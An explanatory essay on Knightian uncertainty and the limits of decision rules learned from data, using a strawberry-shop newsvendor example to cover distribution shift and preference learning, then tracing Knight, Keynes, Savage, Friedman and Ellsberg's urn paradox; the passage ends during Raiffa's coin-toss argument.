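# Knightian uncertainty, entrepreneurial judgment and the limits of learned decision rules

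## What it means to learn a decision rule from data

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which nobody can attach a measured probability, because no adequate set of similar past cases exists. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where people can calculate or measure the probabilities. He held that the most important business decisions call for judgment because they involve this kind of uncertainty.

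Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. Most AI systems learn from past data, and some economists infer that such systems cannot decide well when the situation or the stakes are new. Machine-learning researchers have long known of a similar problem called distribution shift, in which models do worse on data unlike the data they learned from. The main dispute is whether Knightian uncertainty is a separate reason for failure or only an older name for distribution shift. Settling it requires a fairly exact idea of how a decision rule is learned from data, which the example of a small shop can show.

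### One decision, with the probabilities given

A shop owner buys strawberries at $2 a punnet, sells them at $5, and throws away any left at closing. She has to order before she knows how many customers will come. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem.

An *action* is something she can do, here ordering x punnets. A *state* is a way the world may turn out that she does not control, here tomorrow's demand s. The *payoff* u(x, s) is what action x is worth to her in state s, and the *probability* p(s) is how likely that state is. Suppose for now that demand will be 10, 20 or 30 punnets and that she knows the probability of each.

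| Order | Demand 10 (p = 0.3) | Demand 20 (p = 0.4) | Demand 30 (p = 0.3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| 20 | $10 | $60 | $60 | $45 |
| 30 | −$10 | $40 | $90 | $40 |

The last column weights each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. The standard decision problem is to choose the action with the highest such sum:

choose x to maximise Σₛ p(s) · u(x, s)

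Here the answer is 20. *Deep Neural Newsvendor* (Han, Hu and Shen, 2023) gives a general shortcut for finding it. Let b be the cost of each sale she misses ($3 of lost profit) and h the cost of each punnet left over ($2). The best order is the smallest quantity that covers demand with probability at least b/(b + h), which is 0.6 in her case. This is because an extra punnet gains $3 if it sells and loses $2 if it does not, so it is worth adding as long as its chance of selling is above 0.4. An order of 10 covers demand with probability 0.3 and an order of 20 with probability 0.7, so she orders 20.

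Dollars are a proxy for the payoff, and a poor one when the sums are large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example from Daniel Bernoulli, who wrote in 1738 about a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper cannot, although the odds and prizes are the same for both. The shop owner would be in a similar position if her shop were ten thousand times larger. A bad day on the largest order would then cost her $100,000, and she might reasonably prefer the smallest order, which never loses money, even though the ranking by expected dollars would be the same.

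Expected payoff depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, so knowing which outcomes she likes better is not enough. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If getting wet has a utility (a number for how good the outcome is) of 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected payoff, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected payoff, 4.4 against 4. This will matter below, when the payoffs themselves have to come from data.

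### From records to a rule

In practice the owner has a notebook of past demand rather than the probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose it lists demand on nine Saturdays as 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 18, 24 and 30. The simplest method treats the past frequencies as if they were the probabilities. She needs to cover demand on at least 60% of those Saturdays, so she orders 15, the sixth number. She would get the same answer by testing every possible order against the nine Saturdays and keeping the one with the lowest average loss.

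That second description is the one that generalises. The notebook may also record the weather, the day of the week and whether there was a fair in town. Call these inputs z. A learned decision rule is then a function f that takes z and returns an order, and fitting it means choosing, from some family of functions, the one that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [ b · max(dᵢ − f(zᵢ), 0) + h · max(f(zᵢ) − dᵢ, 0) ]

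where dᵢ is demand on past day i. The first term charges for missed sales and the second for waste. Ban and Rudin, in *The big data newsvendor*, proposed learning the order in this single step, in place of first estimating demand and then optimising. Han and colleagues let f be a neural network and tried it on the records of a food supermarket in China. At one setting of the costs, the best competing method had a loss almost 12% higher than the network's.

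The owner wants low loss tomorrow, rather than low average loss on past days. *Dive into Deep Learning*'s chapter "Environment and Distribution Shift" calls the average loss over past cases the empirical risk and the average loss over the whole population the risk. Empirical risk is a good guide to risk when past and future cases are independent draws from one distribution, which the textbook assumes by default. Under this assumption, the guarantees are strong. Han and colleagues split the rule's shortfall against the best possible rule into two parts. One comes from chance in which days are in the notebook, and for a fixed network it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of days n grows. The other comes from the limits of the family of functions, and a bigger network reduces it but increases the first. With many inputs, the combined error can fall very slowly.

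The guarantees weaken when the owner cares more about disasters than averages. *Beyond Expected Profit* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) scores an ordering method by its average loss in the worst slice of cases, counting bad luck both in demand and in the records the method learned from. Under the ordinary expected-payoff standard, four times the data halves the worst-case shortfall. Under the paper's standard, halving the shortfall takes sixteen times the data even for the best possible method, and the simple notebook method can have a shortfall that no amount of data removes. The result depends on treating the variability of the learned order as a danger in itself, which makes more sense for a chain with many similar branches than for one shop. But it shows that high stakes can make learning harder even when the future resembles the past perfectly.

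The future may not always resemble the data from which a rule is learned. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) reports that most work on learning to order stock assumes that all demand data come from the same distribution. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) describes how large retailers such as Amazon and Walmart keep updating their replenishment decisions as data arrive, rather than relying on that assumption.

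### Payoffs that nobody wrote down

The formula above needs b and h, and for strawberries the owner can read them off her invoices. But she also hates turning away a regular customer and is ashamed of throwing out food, and her invoices don't measure either feeling. A computer ordering for her would need numbers for these too, and she may be unable to supply them even though she knows at once which of two days went better.

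In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced the same difficulty with simulated robots, because nobody could write down a formula that rewards a good backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function r to the answers while the robot trained to score well on r. The robot learned to backflip from about an hour of human feedback. Developers now use the same approach to fit language models to human preferences.

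The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

This is a logistic function of the difference in reward. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring a, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting picks the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. If the owner prefers "sold out at four o'clock" to "six punnets in the bin" in 80 comparisons out of 100, the fitted difference is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.4. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

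*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, among them that preferences never run in a circle and that one number per outcome captures everything people care about, and adds that real data often violate them. Even where the formula holds, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) guarantees correct preference probabilities only for the pairs that the data compare. Chains of comparisons can connect two outcomes that nobody compared directly. An outcome that appears in no comparison gets whatever score the fitted function happens to give it.

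Adding a constant to every reward is harmless because it changes neither the formula's predictions nor which option has the highest expected payoff. The size of the gaps is more troublesome, because a gap in r measures how consistently people choose, not how much is at stake. Suppose the owner prefers losing $20 to losing $30 in 99 cases out of 100, and prefers a bad month to bankruptcy just as consistently. The formula gives a gap of about 4.6 in both cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. The distinction hardly matters when choosing between two certain outcomes, but it matters a lot when weighing a small chance of bankruptcy against a likely profit.

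### Three kinds of distribution shift

The world can change even when the payoffs are right and the records are long. The usual classification groups such changes by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes has changed. Here the inputs are the weather and other signals z, and the outcome is demand d.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, p(z), while the relation p(d | z) stays the same. A hot summer brings many more hot days, but demand on a hot day doesn't change. The owner can correct for this by reweighting her records. If hot days made up 10% of the notebook and will make up 40% of the season, each hot day in the notebook should count as four days and each cooler day as two-thirds of a day. The correction fails if a kind of day has zero probability in the old data because, as Dive into Deep Learning points out, the weight it needs is infinite.

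*Label shift* is a change in how often the outcomes occur, p(d), while each outcome still produces the same signals, p(z | d). It suits cases where the outcome causes the signals, as a disease causes symptoms. In the shop, the signal could be reservations phoned in the evening before. Suppose one day in five is busy, and the reservation list is full before 80% of busy days and 20% of quiet ones. A full list then means a 50% chance of a busy day. If an office block opens nearby and half of all days become busy, a full list means an 80% chance, and an owner who follows a rule fitted to the old records will order too little. She can detect the change before counting any day's demand, because the share of evenings with a full list rises from 32% to 50%, and only an even mix of busy and quiet days produces that figure. This calculation works if the new days are all of kinds she has seen before.

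*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(d | z). For example, a rival opens across the road, and a sunny Saturday that used to sell 30 punnets sells 12, although the weather and the calendar look the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift for any method that learns from examples, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in that relation. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which every cat becomes a dog overnight while the pictures stay the same. Until new labels arrive, nobody can tell from the data that anything has changed. The textbook adds that such drastic changes are rare and that most relations drift slowly enough for regular refitting to keep up. Theorists can also bound the damage a shift does, given some measure of its size.

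### Something never sold

Even when demand keeps the same distribution, the owner's records can leave out the part of it that her decision depends on. A till counts sales, and sales stop when the shelf is empty. Suppose she has never ordered more than 12 punnets and sells out four days in five. Twelve covers demand only about 20% of the time and she wants 60%, so she should order more. She can't work out how much more from her notebook, because demand on the other days might have been 13 or 300. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024) proved in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* that in this position no method can be guaranteed to match the best order, even with infinitely many past days to learn from.

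With strawberries, she can solve this easily by ordering 40 one Saturday and seeing what happens, at a cost of at most $80.

A new product is harder, though forecasters have methods for it. *New Fashion Products Performance Forecasting* (2025) surveys models that predict a garment's sales from its similarity to garments already on the market. *Data-driven inventory management for new products* (2025) trains a network on similar existing products, uses it to simulate demand for the new one, and corrects the simulation as real sales come in. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, considers failure "almost guaranteed" on inputs outside the training data. These views can both be right, because whether a product lies outside the data depends on how someone describes it. A product that may have no precedent in the shop as "mango ice cream" has dozens as "a cold dessert at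 $4". The learning method does not determine which description to use. Han and colleagues, for instance, assume that someone has already picked the relevant inputs.

Even researchers who test ordering methods against surprises have to quantify those surprises. One trial in *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model* (2026) adds a shock that roughly quadruples typical demand for two of the products and almost never appears in past records. The experimenters set its probability at 5%.

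Now suppose the owner considers mortgaging her house to manufacture a drink that nobody in the country sells. Her notebook has no sales of it, and it is far from clear which existing drinks resemble it. Her recorded preferences are about punnets in the bin and customers turned away, not the loss of a home. She also cannot try the idea out for $80. A decision rule learned from her records would have to handle a product the shop has never sold, at stakes it has never faced.

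## 1921: Frank Knight separates uncertainty from risk

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) took as his example of a business decision a manufacturer considering whether to spend heavily on extending his factory. Like the shop owner with her untried drink, the manufacturer has no record of similar cases from which to work out the odds.

Knight, then an associate professor at the State University of Iowa, was trying to explain why business profit exists at all, since the standard theory of perfect competition implies that it should not. When everyone knows what a product will sell for, rival firms bid up wages, rents and the price of materials until no profit remains. This holds even if conditions change, as long as people can foresee the changes. It also holds when outcomes depend on chance, if people know the odds, because a firm can then count its average losses as an ordinary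 cost. So Knight looked for a kind of ignorance that leaves people without odds, and he needed a theory of probability to describe it.

### Dice, fires and factories

Anyone can work out the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without rolling it. Knight called this *a priori* probability and thought that business people almost never meet it. An insurer can't work out a building's chance of burning down this way, so it has to count how many similar buildings burned in the past. This gives a *statistical* probability, which business people use all the time. Knight called the third kind *estimates*. People still form a view of their chances in these cases, but there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

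The three kinds of probability differ in how closely the cases in a class resemble one another. Two throws of a die differ only in ways nobody can trace. Two warehouses in the same insurance class differ in their wiring and tenants, and the insurer ignores some of those differences to get enough cases to count. An estimate is made without such a class, or with one too small to be useful.

Knight emphasized classification because he thought all prediction depends on it. No two things are alike in every respect, so people assume that things alike in some ways will be alike in others, and they group the same things differently for different purposes. The shop owner, for example, could class her mango ice cream as unprecedented or as one of dozens of cold desserts. A badly chosen class gives a misleading number even when the records are excellent. American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower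 death rate than the population of the United States, but this did not show that the Philippines were healthier, because the population at home included the old and the sick.

When similar cases can be grouped well enough to measure the probability of a loss, the danger to a business more or less disappears. Some of a champagne maker's bottles burst, but roughly the same share bursts every year. If the share is 5% and a bottle costs $2 to fill, each surviving bottle has cost about $2.11. Every rival makes the same calculation, customers pay the extra 11 cents, and no producer gains or loses from the bursting. The size of the share hardly matters, provided that producers know it.

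A family with one house cannot average its losses, but an insurer can average them across many houses. Suppose 1,000 houses each have a 1% chance of burning in a year, independently of one another. The insurer expects 10 fires, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), or about 3, which is nearly a third of the expected number. With 100,000 houses, it expects 1,000 fires, with a standard deviation of about 31, or 3%. Each family can then exchange a small chance of ruin for a fixed premium. Knight noted that real fires spread from house to house, so averaging works less well than the formula suggests. He reserved the word *risk* for measurable dangers like these.

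The manufacturer measures what he can and estimates how the extension will turn out. Knight concluded that nobody can put a number on the probability that such an estimate is wrong. It can't be calculated from first principles, and the decision is "so entirely unique" that there are too few similar cases to work it out from.

### A difference of degree

Knight thought the line between risk and uncertainty was less sharp than summaries of his work often suggest. He called the difference between estimates and statistical probabilities "a matter of degree only". Cases range from nearly identical lives in an insurance table to nearly unique acts of judgment, and he doubted that perfectly identical or absolutely unique cases ever occur in practice. Since nothing is absolutely unique, anyone can form a class by accepting a loose enough resemblance. For example, someone could calculate what share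 of past factory extensions paid off. Knight found it hard to imagine anyone relying on that figure, but he left open whether it might mean something.

In the next chapter, Knight surveys the whole range in insurance. He reported that life insurers can calculate probabilities almost as exactly as one can for dice. Fire insurers sort buildings into thousands of classes but still have to use judgment within each class. At the other extreme, underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure businesses against the postponement of a coronation, or guarantee the weather in a place that had no weather records. If the underwriters were cautious and competent, the premiums covered the losses.

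Knight was not entirely consistent about this. In summing up his chapter on probability, he wrote that business decisions are in general far too unique for statistics to be any guide. This claim is much stronger, and better records could overturn it. A firm with detailed records of ten thousand factory extensions would have a class of cases that Knight's manufacturer lacked, though it would still have to decide which of them resembled its own. The weaker claim implies that a learned decision rule becomes gradually less reliable as the present resembles the past less. Distribution shift can have the same effect, so on this point Knight offers no separate reason for such rules to fail.

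### An estimate, and confidence in the estimate

Knight compared making an estimate to looking into an urn of red and black balls without being allowed to count them. Someone who knows only that the urn holds both colours has to bet as if the chances were even, while someone who has counted the balls knows the odds exactly.

That person forms a view of the proportions and also judges how far to trust it. Knight insisted on separating the two, disagreeing with the economist Irving Fisher, who recognised only one. People's actions depend as much on their confidence in an opinion as on how favourable it is. Two manufacturers may both expect a factory extension to earn $200,000 a year, but if one has built several factories and the other is guessing, they will probably act differently.

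How the two views combine is less clear. Knight treated the result as a product. A man who gives a venture an 80% chance, and gives his own judgment a 75% chance of being sound, would then feel 60% confident. This is correct only if the venture is bound to fail whenever his judgment is unsound. In general,

P(success) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × q

where q is the chance of success when his judgment is unsound. If q is 0.4, the answer is 70%. But q is the chance of success in the cases he has misunderstood, and he has little basis for putting a number on it.

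Knight's dissertation supervisor, Allyn Young, also objected to how Knight described estimates. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024) report in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* that Young wrote "Nonsense!" on a draft beside the claim that an estimate takes the form of a single fraction. Young pointed out that opinions in business are seldom about heads or tails and usually concern the shape of a whole range of possibilities. Knight seems to have ignored him. Young had a point, since the manufacturer needs to know not just whether the extension will succeed but how much it might earn or lose.

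### Judging the judge

The manufacturer's decision can also be grouped with other decisions of every sort by the same person, instead of with factory extensions by many people. Knight thought that an "astounding number" of real decisions rest on this kind of grouping. If a manager has been right in 70 of 100 varied decisions, her employer has some reason to trust the next one, even if nobody has ever faced the situation it concerns. The class is made up of acts of judgment, which can be alike even when the situations are not. Knight used the same idea to explain how Lloyd's could survive on policies that had nothing else in common.

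An employer who cannot measure the odds in a new situation may still be able to measure how often a decision maker, human or machine, has been right in situations that were new at the time. Someone who cannot put a probability on an event may therefore still have evidence about whom, or what, to trust.

Knight gave several reasons why the method has only limited use with people. A working life is short, and the important causes of a decision lie inside the person who makes it, where an outsider cannot describe or control them. People insured against their own mistakes have less reason to avoid them, which economists call *moral hazard*. Skill is also hard to tell from luck. Knight observed that a poor golfer sometimes sinks a twenty-foot putt and a good one sometimes misses from three feet.

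After n decisions, the measured success rate of someone no better than a coin toss has a standard error of √(0.25/n). A 60% record is therefore two standard errors above chance only after about 100 decisions. A manager who makes two factory-sized decisions a year would need about fifty years to make that many.

A machine avoids some of these limits because its developer can keep it unchanged, copy it, and give it thousands of cases in a day. But a new factory still takes years to succeed or fail, and old cases are a poor test of the machine if its training data included their outcomes. An update may also change how the machine judges, which would make its earlier record out of date.

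Using even a long track record requires choosing a reference class, because the record is evidence mainly about similar decisions. Knight noted that people trust a man's judgment within a particular field, and a hundred good orders for strawberries are little evidence that someone can judge whether to build a factory. An employer who relies on a track record no longer has to compare the factory with past factories, but she still has to judge whether this decision resembles the ones on the record. The record is most useful here if it includes many decisions that had no close precedent when the person made them.

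Knight discussed judgment as a capacity of people and animals. He saw their tendency to err as a sign that thought is not mechanical, because "machines, generally speaking, do not make mistakes", although he warned against drawing conclusions from the crude machines of his day. Learned decision rules make many mistakes, and his description of judgment also fits them rather well. He wrote that people infer largely "from our experience of the past as a whole", much as they guess a distance by eye, and can say very little about how they did it. If that is right, human judgment is itself learned from past cases, and nothing in his description explains why a machine could not have it.

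### Where profit comes from

Knight could now explain profit. An entrepreneur hires labour, land and equipment at prices fixed in advance, and sells the product later. Her profit is whatever remains:

π = R − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

Here R is the revenue, xᵢ is the amount of input i, and wᵢ is the price she has promised to pay for it. She does not know R when she makes the promise. The prices wᵢ depend on what rival entrepreneurs bid, which depends on what they expect to earn.

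Suppose a venture will bring in $3 million or nothing, and everyone knows that the chance of success is one half. Its average revenue is $1.5 million. Rivals who can spread their money over many such ventures will bid until the inputs cost $1.5 million, so their gains and losses cancel out. Now suppose that nobody can measure the chance, and most people put it at one in three. The inputs then cost only $1 million. An entrepreneur who thinks the chance is one half, and is right, makes $500,000 on average. If the chance is really one in five, she loses $400,000 on average. Knight therefore described profit as a margin of error in the calculations of the people who failed to bid more. He expected entrepreneurs as a class to lose money in a population with little ability and a lot of courage.

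An entrepreneur cannot insure herself against being wrong, partly because of moral hazard and partly because no insurer can measure the odds. A specialist might agree to take over the venture's uncertainty, but he would then have to replace her judgment with his own, which would make him the entrepreneur.

The same reasoning explains why firms have bosses, and economists later built a fuller theory of the firm on it. Confident people guarantee a fixed income to more doubtful ones and keep whatever is left. They also take control, because hardly anyone would guarantee the results of another person's work without the power to direct it, or accept direction without the guarantee. Without uncertainty, there might still be managers, but they would do routine work for a wage.

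Firms can also pool their own decisions. A promoter who launches many companies expects a good number to fail and relies on a few large successes. If he knew exactly how good his judgment was and made enough decisions, his uncertainty would become risk. Knight concluded that true profit remains only where people cannot tell how good a judgment is, or where nobody has grouped enough decisions.

On Knight's account, if everyone knew how accurate a machine's decisions were, and every firm could rent it, competition would bid away the gains from using it. The machine would earn a rental, like a lathe. Since a machine has no money of its own to lose, whoever pays the wages when it makes a mistake would still be the entrepreneur. An owner who hands decisions to a machine still exercises control because, as Langlois and Cosgel (1993) stress in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, control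 for Knight consists mainly of choosing who will do the controlling.

### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

The British economist John Maynard Keynes reached a similar conclusion the same year by a different route. He regarded probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and saw no reason why every such relation should have a number. One of his examples was a lawsuit over a beauty contest. Some 6,000 women had sent in photographs, 50 were left to compete for 12 prizes, and one of these finalists sued after losing her chance through the organiser's fault. An appeal judge put the average chance at about one in four. But the plaintiff had come top in her district, which made her chance better than that of finalists who had not, and the result depended on one man's taste. Keynes thought no method could turn these facts into a number.

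He also thought people cannot always rank probabilities. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, the chance of rain may be neither greater than, less than, nor equal to the chance of no rain.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, applied the idea to investment. The prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead are uncertain in his sense, and he wrote of such matters that "we simply do not know." The weather is only moderately uncertain, and roulette is not uncertain. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, explains that Keynes treated measurable risk as the special case and uncertainty as a matter of degree, which brings him close to Knight.

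The copper example differs from the factory example because copper's long price history provides plenty of past cases. The difficulty is presumably that whatever produced those prices may not be at work in twenty years, and a machine with every copper price ever recorded would have the same problem.

People have to act despite uncertainty, and Keynes listed three habits that help them do so. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience justifies, they assume that current prices sum up the future correctly, and they copy the majority. These habits work until new fears or hopes lead people to abandon them, often suddenly. A decision rule fitted to what investors did in calm years would reproduce the same habits, and could pass for good judgment until the investors changed their minds.

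### What Knight meant

Scholars still disagree about what Knight meant by uncertainty. *Knightian Uncertainty in Entrepreneurship Research* (Dorobat, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 238 articles from seven disciplines and found fair agreement within disciplines but not between them. On the most familiar reading, people facing uncertainty have no probabilities. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that people can always assign probabilities.

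LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that Knight never denied this. In their view, he assumed that people act as if they had probabilities, and by uncertainty he meant a situation in which insurance markets collapse. Moral hazard can cause such a collapse, and so can *adverse selection*, in which people who know they are bad risks buy the most cover. Barzel (1987), in *Knight's 'Moral Hazard' Theory of Organization*, also finds in Knight's work a theory of the firm based on moral hazard, alongside the better-known one based on uncertainty.

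Much in Knight's text supports this reading. Knight wrote that people do express their chances as a fraction, and that for a single isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether they can measure the odds. He also wrote that uniqueness alone does not explain why businesses cannot insure their decisions. If LeRoy and Singell are right, uncertainty does not prevent a machine from deciding well, but it may prevent anyone from insuring its decisions. Insurance might make the machine's owner, though not the machine itself, careless about using it where it is weak. The developer may also know more about the machine's failures than the insurer does.

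Langlois and Cosgel think this reading turns Knight into a forerunner of the economics of the 1980s. In the standard model of the used-car market, the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" and the buyer does not, but both know what a lemon is. Under Knight's uncertainty, they argue, people lack even the categories. A homeowner and an insurer can agree on what "the house burns down" means, but a manufacturer has to work out what might happen before he can ask how likely each outcome is. No contract can cover outcomes that nobody has thought of, so someone has to own the firm and decide what to do when they occur. A machine that only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of outcomes would then need some way to extend the list, because good probabilities would not make up for missing outcomes.

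Not knowing which outcomes are possible would be a more distinctive problem than a shortage of data, but the evidence that Knight had it in mind is mixed. He said that competition removes profit only if people know all the possible outcomes as well as their probabilities. But in his factory example, the problem is that too few similar cases exist, and he never suggests that the manufacturer cannot imagine the results. He wrote only one sentence about events that nobody expected, which he added "for completeness".

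Townsend and colleagues propose that Knight combined three ideas: the future is really undetermined, people know only part of what bears on it, and they act on their beliefs about it. They draw on Knight's student notes and drafts with Young's comments. In one comment, Young congratulated him for having "come around" on the ignorance theory, the view that chance is only a name for causes we do not know. Townsend and colleagues add that entrepreneurs create new possibilities by acting, so nobody could build a complete "world model", a description from which the consequences of every action would follow. They doubt that larger AI systems could escape this limit.

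An undetermined future cannot separate uncertainty from risk, though, because Knight thought the fall of a die was really undetermined too, and dice have the most exact probabilities of all. In the same chapter he wrote that the world is knowable so far beyond our actual powers that any real inconsistency in it "may be ignored". Townsend and colleagues also quote a later essay in which he called the conflict between scientific explanation and human initiative insurmountable for the time being. Of their three ideas, partial knowledge matters more than an undetermined future for comparing people with machines, because it limits each according to what it has observed and can infer, whereas an undetermined future would limit both equally.

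## 1926 to 1961: subjective probability and Ellsberg's objection

Knight held that nobody could measure the probability that a factory extension would pay. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly a person believes that it will. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg quotes Ramsey's definition of the degree of a belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act upon it". If a manufacturer will bet $1 that the extension will pay only when she stands to win at least $2, her degree of belief that it will pay is one third. She can make that bet without any record of other factories.

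The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, working separately, showed why such degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose the manufacturer places a value of 60 cents on each of two tickets, one that pays $1 if the extension succeeds and one that pays $1 if it fails. Someone can sell her both for $1.20, and she will collect only $1 whatever happens. If she values each at 40 cents, someone can buy both from her for 80 cents and collect the $1. She avoids a certain loss, which gamblers call a *Dutch book*, only if the two values add up to $1.

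This argument assumes that she will take either side of any bet at her stated price. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt obliged to do this. If she instead offered to buy either ticket for 30 cents and sell either for 70, nobody could make a certain profit from her (a Dutch book), and she would not have to settle on a probability.

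### Savage's axioms

The American statistician Leonard Savage started from choices between actions instead of prices for bets. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) gives the example of a man finishing an omelet. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check, or throw it away. Each action has one consequence if the egg is good and another if it is rotten. For example, breaking a rotten egg into the bowl ruins the other five. The actions, states and consequences form the same kind of table as the shop owner's, but Savage began without probabilities or payoffs and derived both from the person's choices.

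He used seven axioms. One is that a person can rank any two actions, and that the ranking never runs in a circle. Another, the *sure-thing principle*, is that if two actions have the same result in some state, that result does not affect the choice between them. A third is that a person never picks an action that another action beats. A fourth is that the size of a prize does not affect which event a person would rather bet on to win it. Someone who would rather bet $10 on rain than on sunshine would also rather bet $1,000 on rain. The other three axioms are more technical, and allow exact numbers in place of rankings.

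Savage proved that anyone who obeys all seven acts as if she had a probability p(s) for every state and a utility u for every consequence, and preferred action f to action g exactly when

Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) > Σₛ p(s) · u(g(s))

Economists call this *subjective expected utility*. The formula is the same as the shop owner's, except that p comes from her choices instead of her notebook.

To find the manufacturer's probability, someone could offer her a choice between $1,000 if the extension pays and $1,000 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, k of them red. She will probably choose the extension when k is 5 and the urn when k is 95. If she switches at 35, her probability is 0.35. The method works no matter how unusual the factory is.

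Savage did not think people always obey the axioms. He wanted the axioms mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he never found it hard to reverse one of the three preferences.

### Friedman's conclusion

Milton Friedman, a former student of Knight's, rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty in a 1962 textbook. "I do not believe it is valid," he wrote, in a passage that Bhidé quotes in *Uncertainty and Enterprise*. Citing Savage, he held that "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Kenneth Arrow had complained more mildly in 1951 that Knight's uncertainties behaved surprisingly like ordinary probabilities.

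This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that unique events cannot have probabilities, but a weaker one to Knight, who knew that people form estimates and doubted that anyone could check them. The 0.35 describes the manufacturer's belief, and she may be quite wrong about the factory. Savage's axioms require her choices to be consistent with one another, but they don't require her to be accurate. Binmore gives the example of a gambler who feels lucky at roulette. If she bets consistently, her probabilities satisfy the axioms even though they differ from the true odds. A learned decision rule can likewise produce consistent probabilities for cases unlike any in its data, but those probabilities may be worthless.

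Knight's explanation of profit also still holds, because everyone bidding for a venture can assign probabilities to its outcomes even when no record shows whose are best. Bhidé similarly objects that Friedman's approach leaves out ignorance, mistakes and disagreement.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg looked for choices that no probabilities could explain. Knight had supposed that someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls must bet as if the chances were even. Ellsberg replied that if this were true, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty would hardly matter to what people do. He thought Knight was wrong about how people would bet, and that their actual choices supported the distinction better than Knight's argument did.

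His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between I and II, and then between III and IV. The most common answers were I and IV. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, black and yellow, with r equal to 1/3. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, the expected utility of each bet is just its chance of paying. The two choices then imply

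I over II: r > b, so b < 1/3

IV over III: b + y > r + y, so b > 1/3

No probability of black is consistent with both choices. Changing the prize or assuming a stronger dislike of risk does not remove the conflict, since every bet has the same two possible results. The choices break the sure-thing principle. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in paying $100 on yellow instead of nothing, so someone who disregards yellow and prefers I to II must also prefer III to IV.

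People seem to prefer I and IV because they know the odds, which are one third and two thirds. The chance that II pays could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, and the chance that III pays could be anywhere from one third to one. Ellsberg called this shortage of reliable information about the odds *ambiguity*. Economists later devised decision rules that reproduce these choices.

### Mistake or good sense?

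Ellsberg tried his examples informally on some of the leading theorists. Gerard Debreu, Robert Schlaifer and Paul Samuelson followed the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey broke them cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Savage also broke them, and wanted to stand by his choices when Ellsberg last tested him.

Ellsberg made the same choices and thought they could not simply be dismissed as irrational. He imagined a follower of Savage objecting that a person's best estimate already accounts for the bad possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. Ellsberg's cautious subject replies that he would rely on his best estimate if he were betting pennies, but when the stakes are important and he knows the estimate rests on little evidence, he also wants to know how badly he might reasonably expect to do.

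Raiffa argued in the same issue of the journal that the choices are a mistake. His argument adds a fair coin toss before the draw. Plan A is to take bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, and plan B is to take bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should apparently prefer plan A, since it gives her the bet she likes better however the coin lands. But if the ball is red, plan A wins on heads and plan B on tails. If it is black, A wins on tails and B on heads. If it is yellow, both win on tails. Both plans therefore win half the time, whatever the urn contains.

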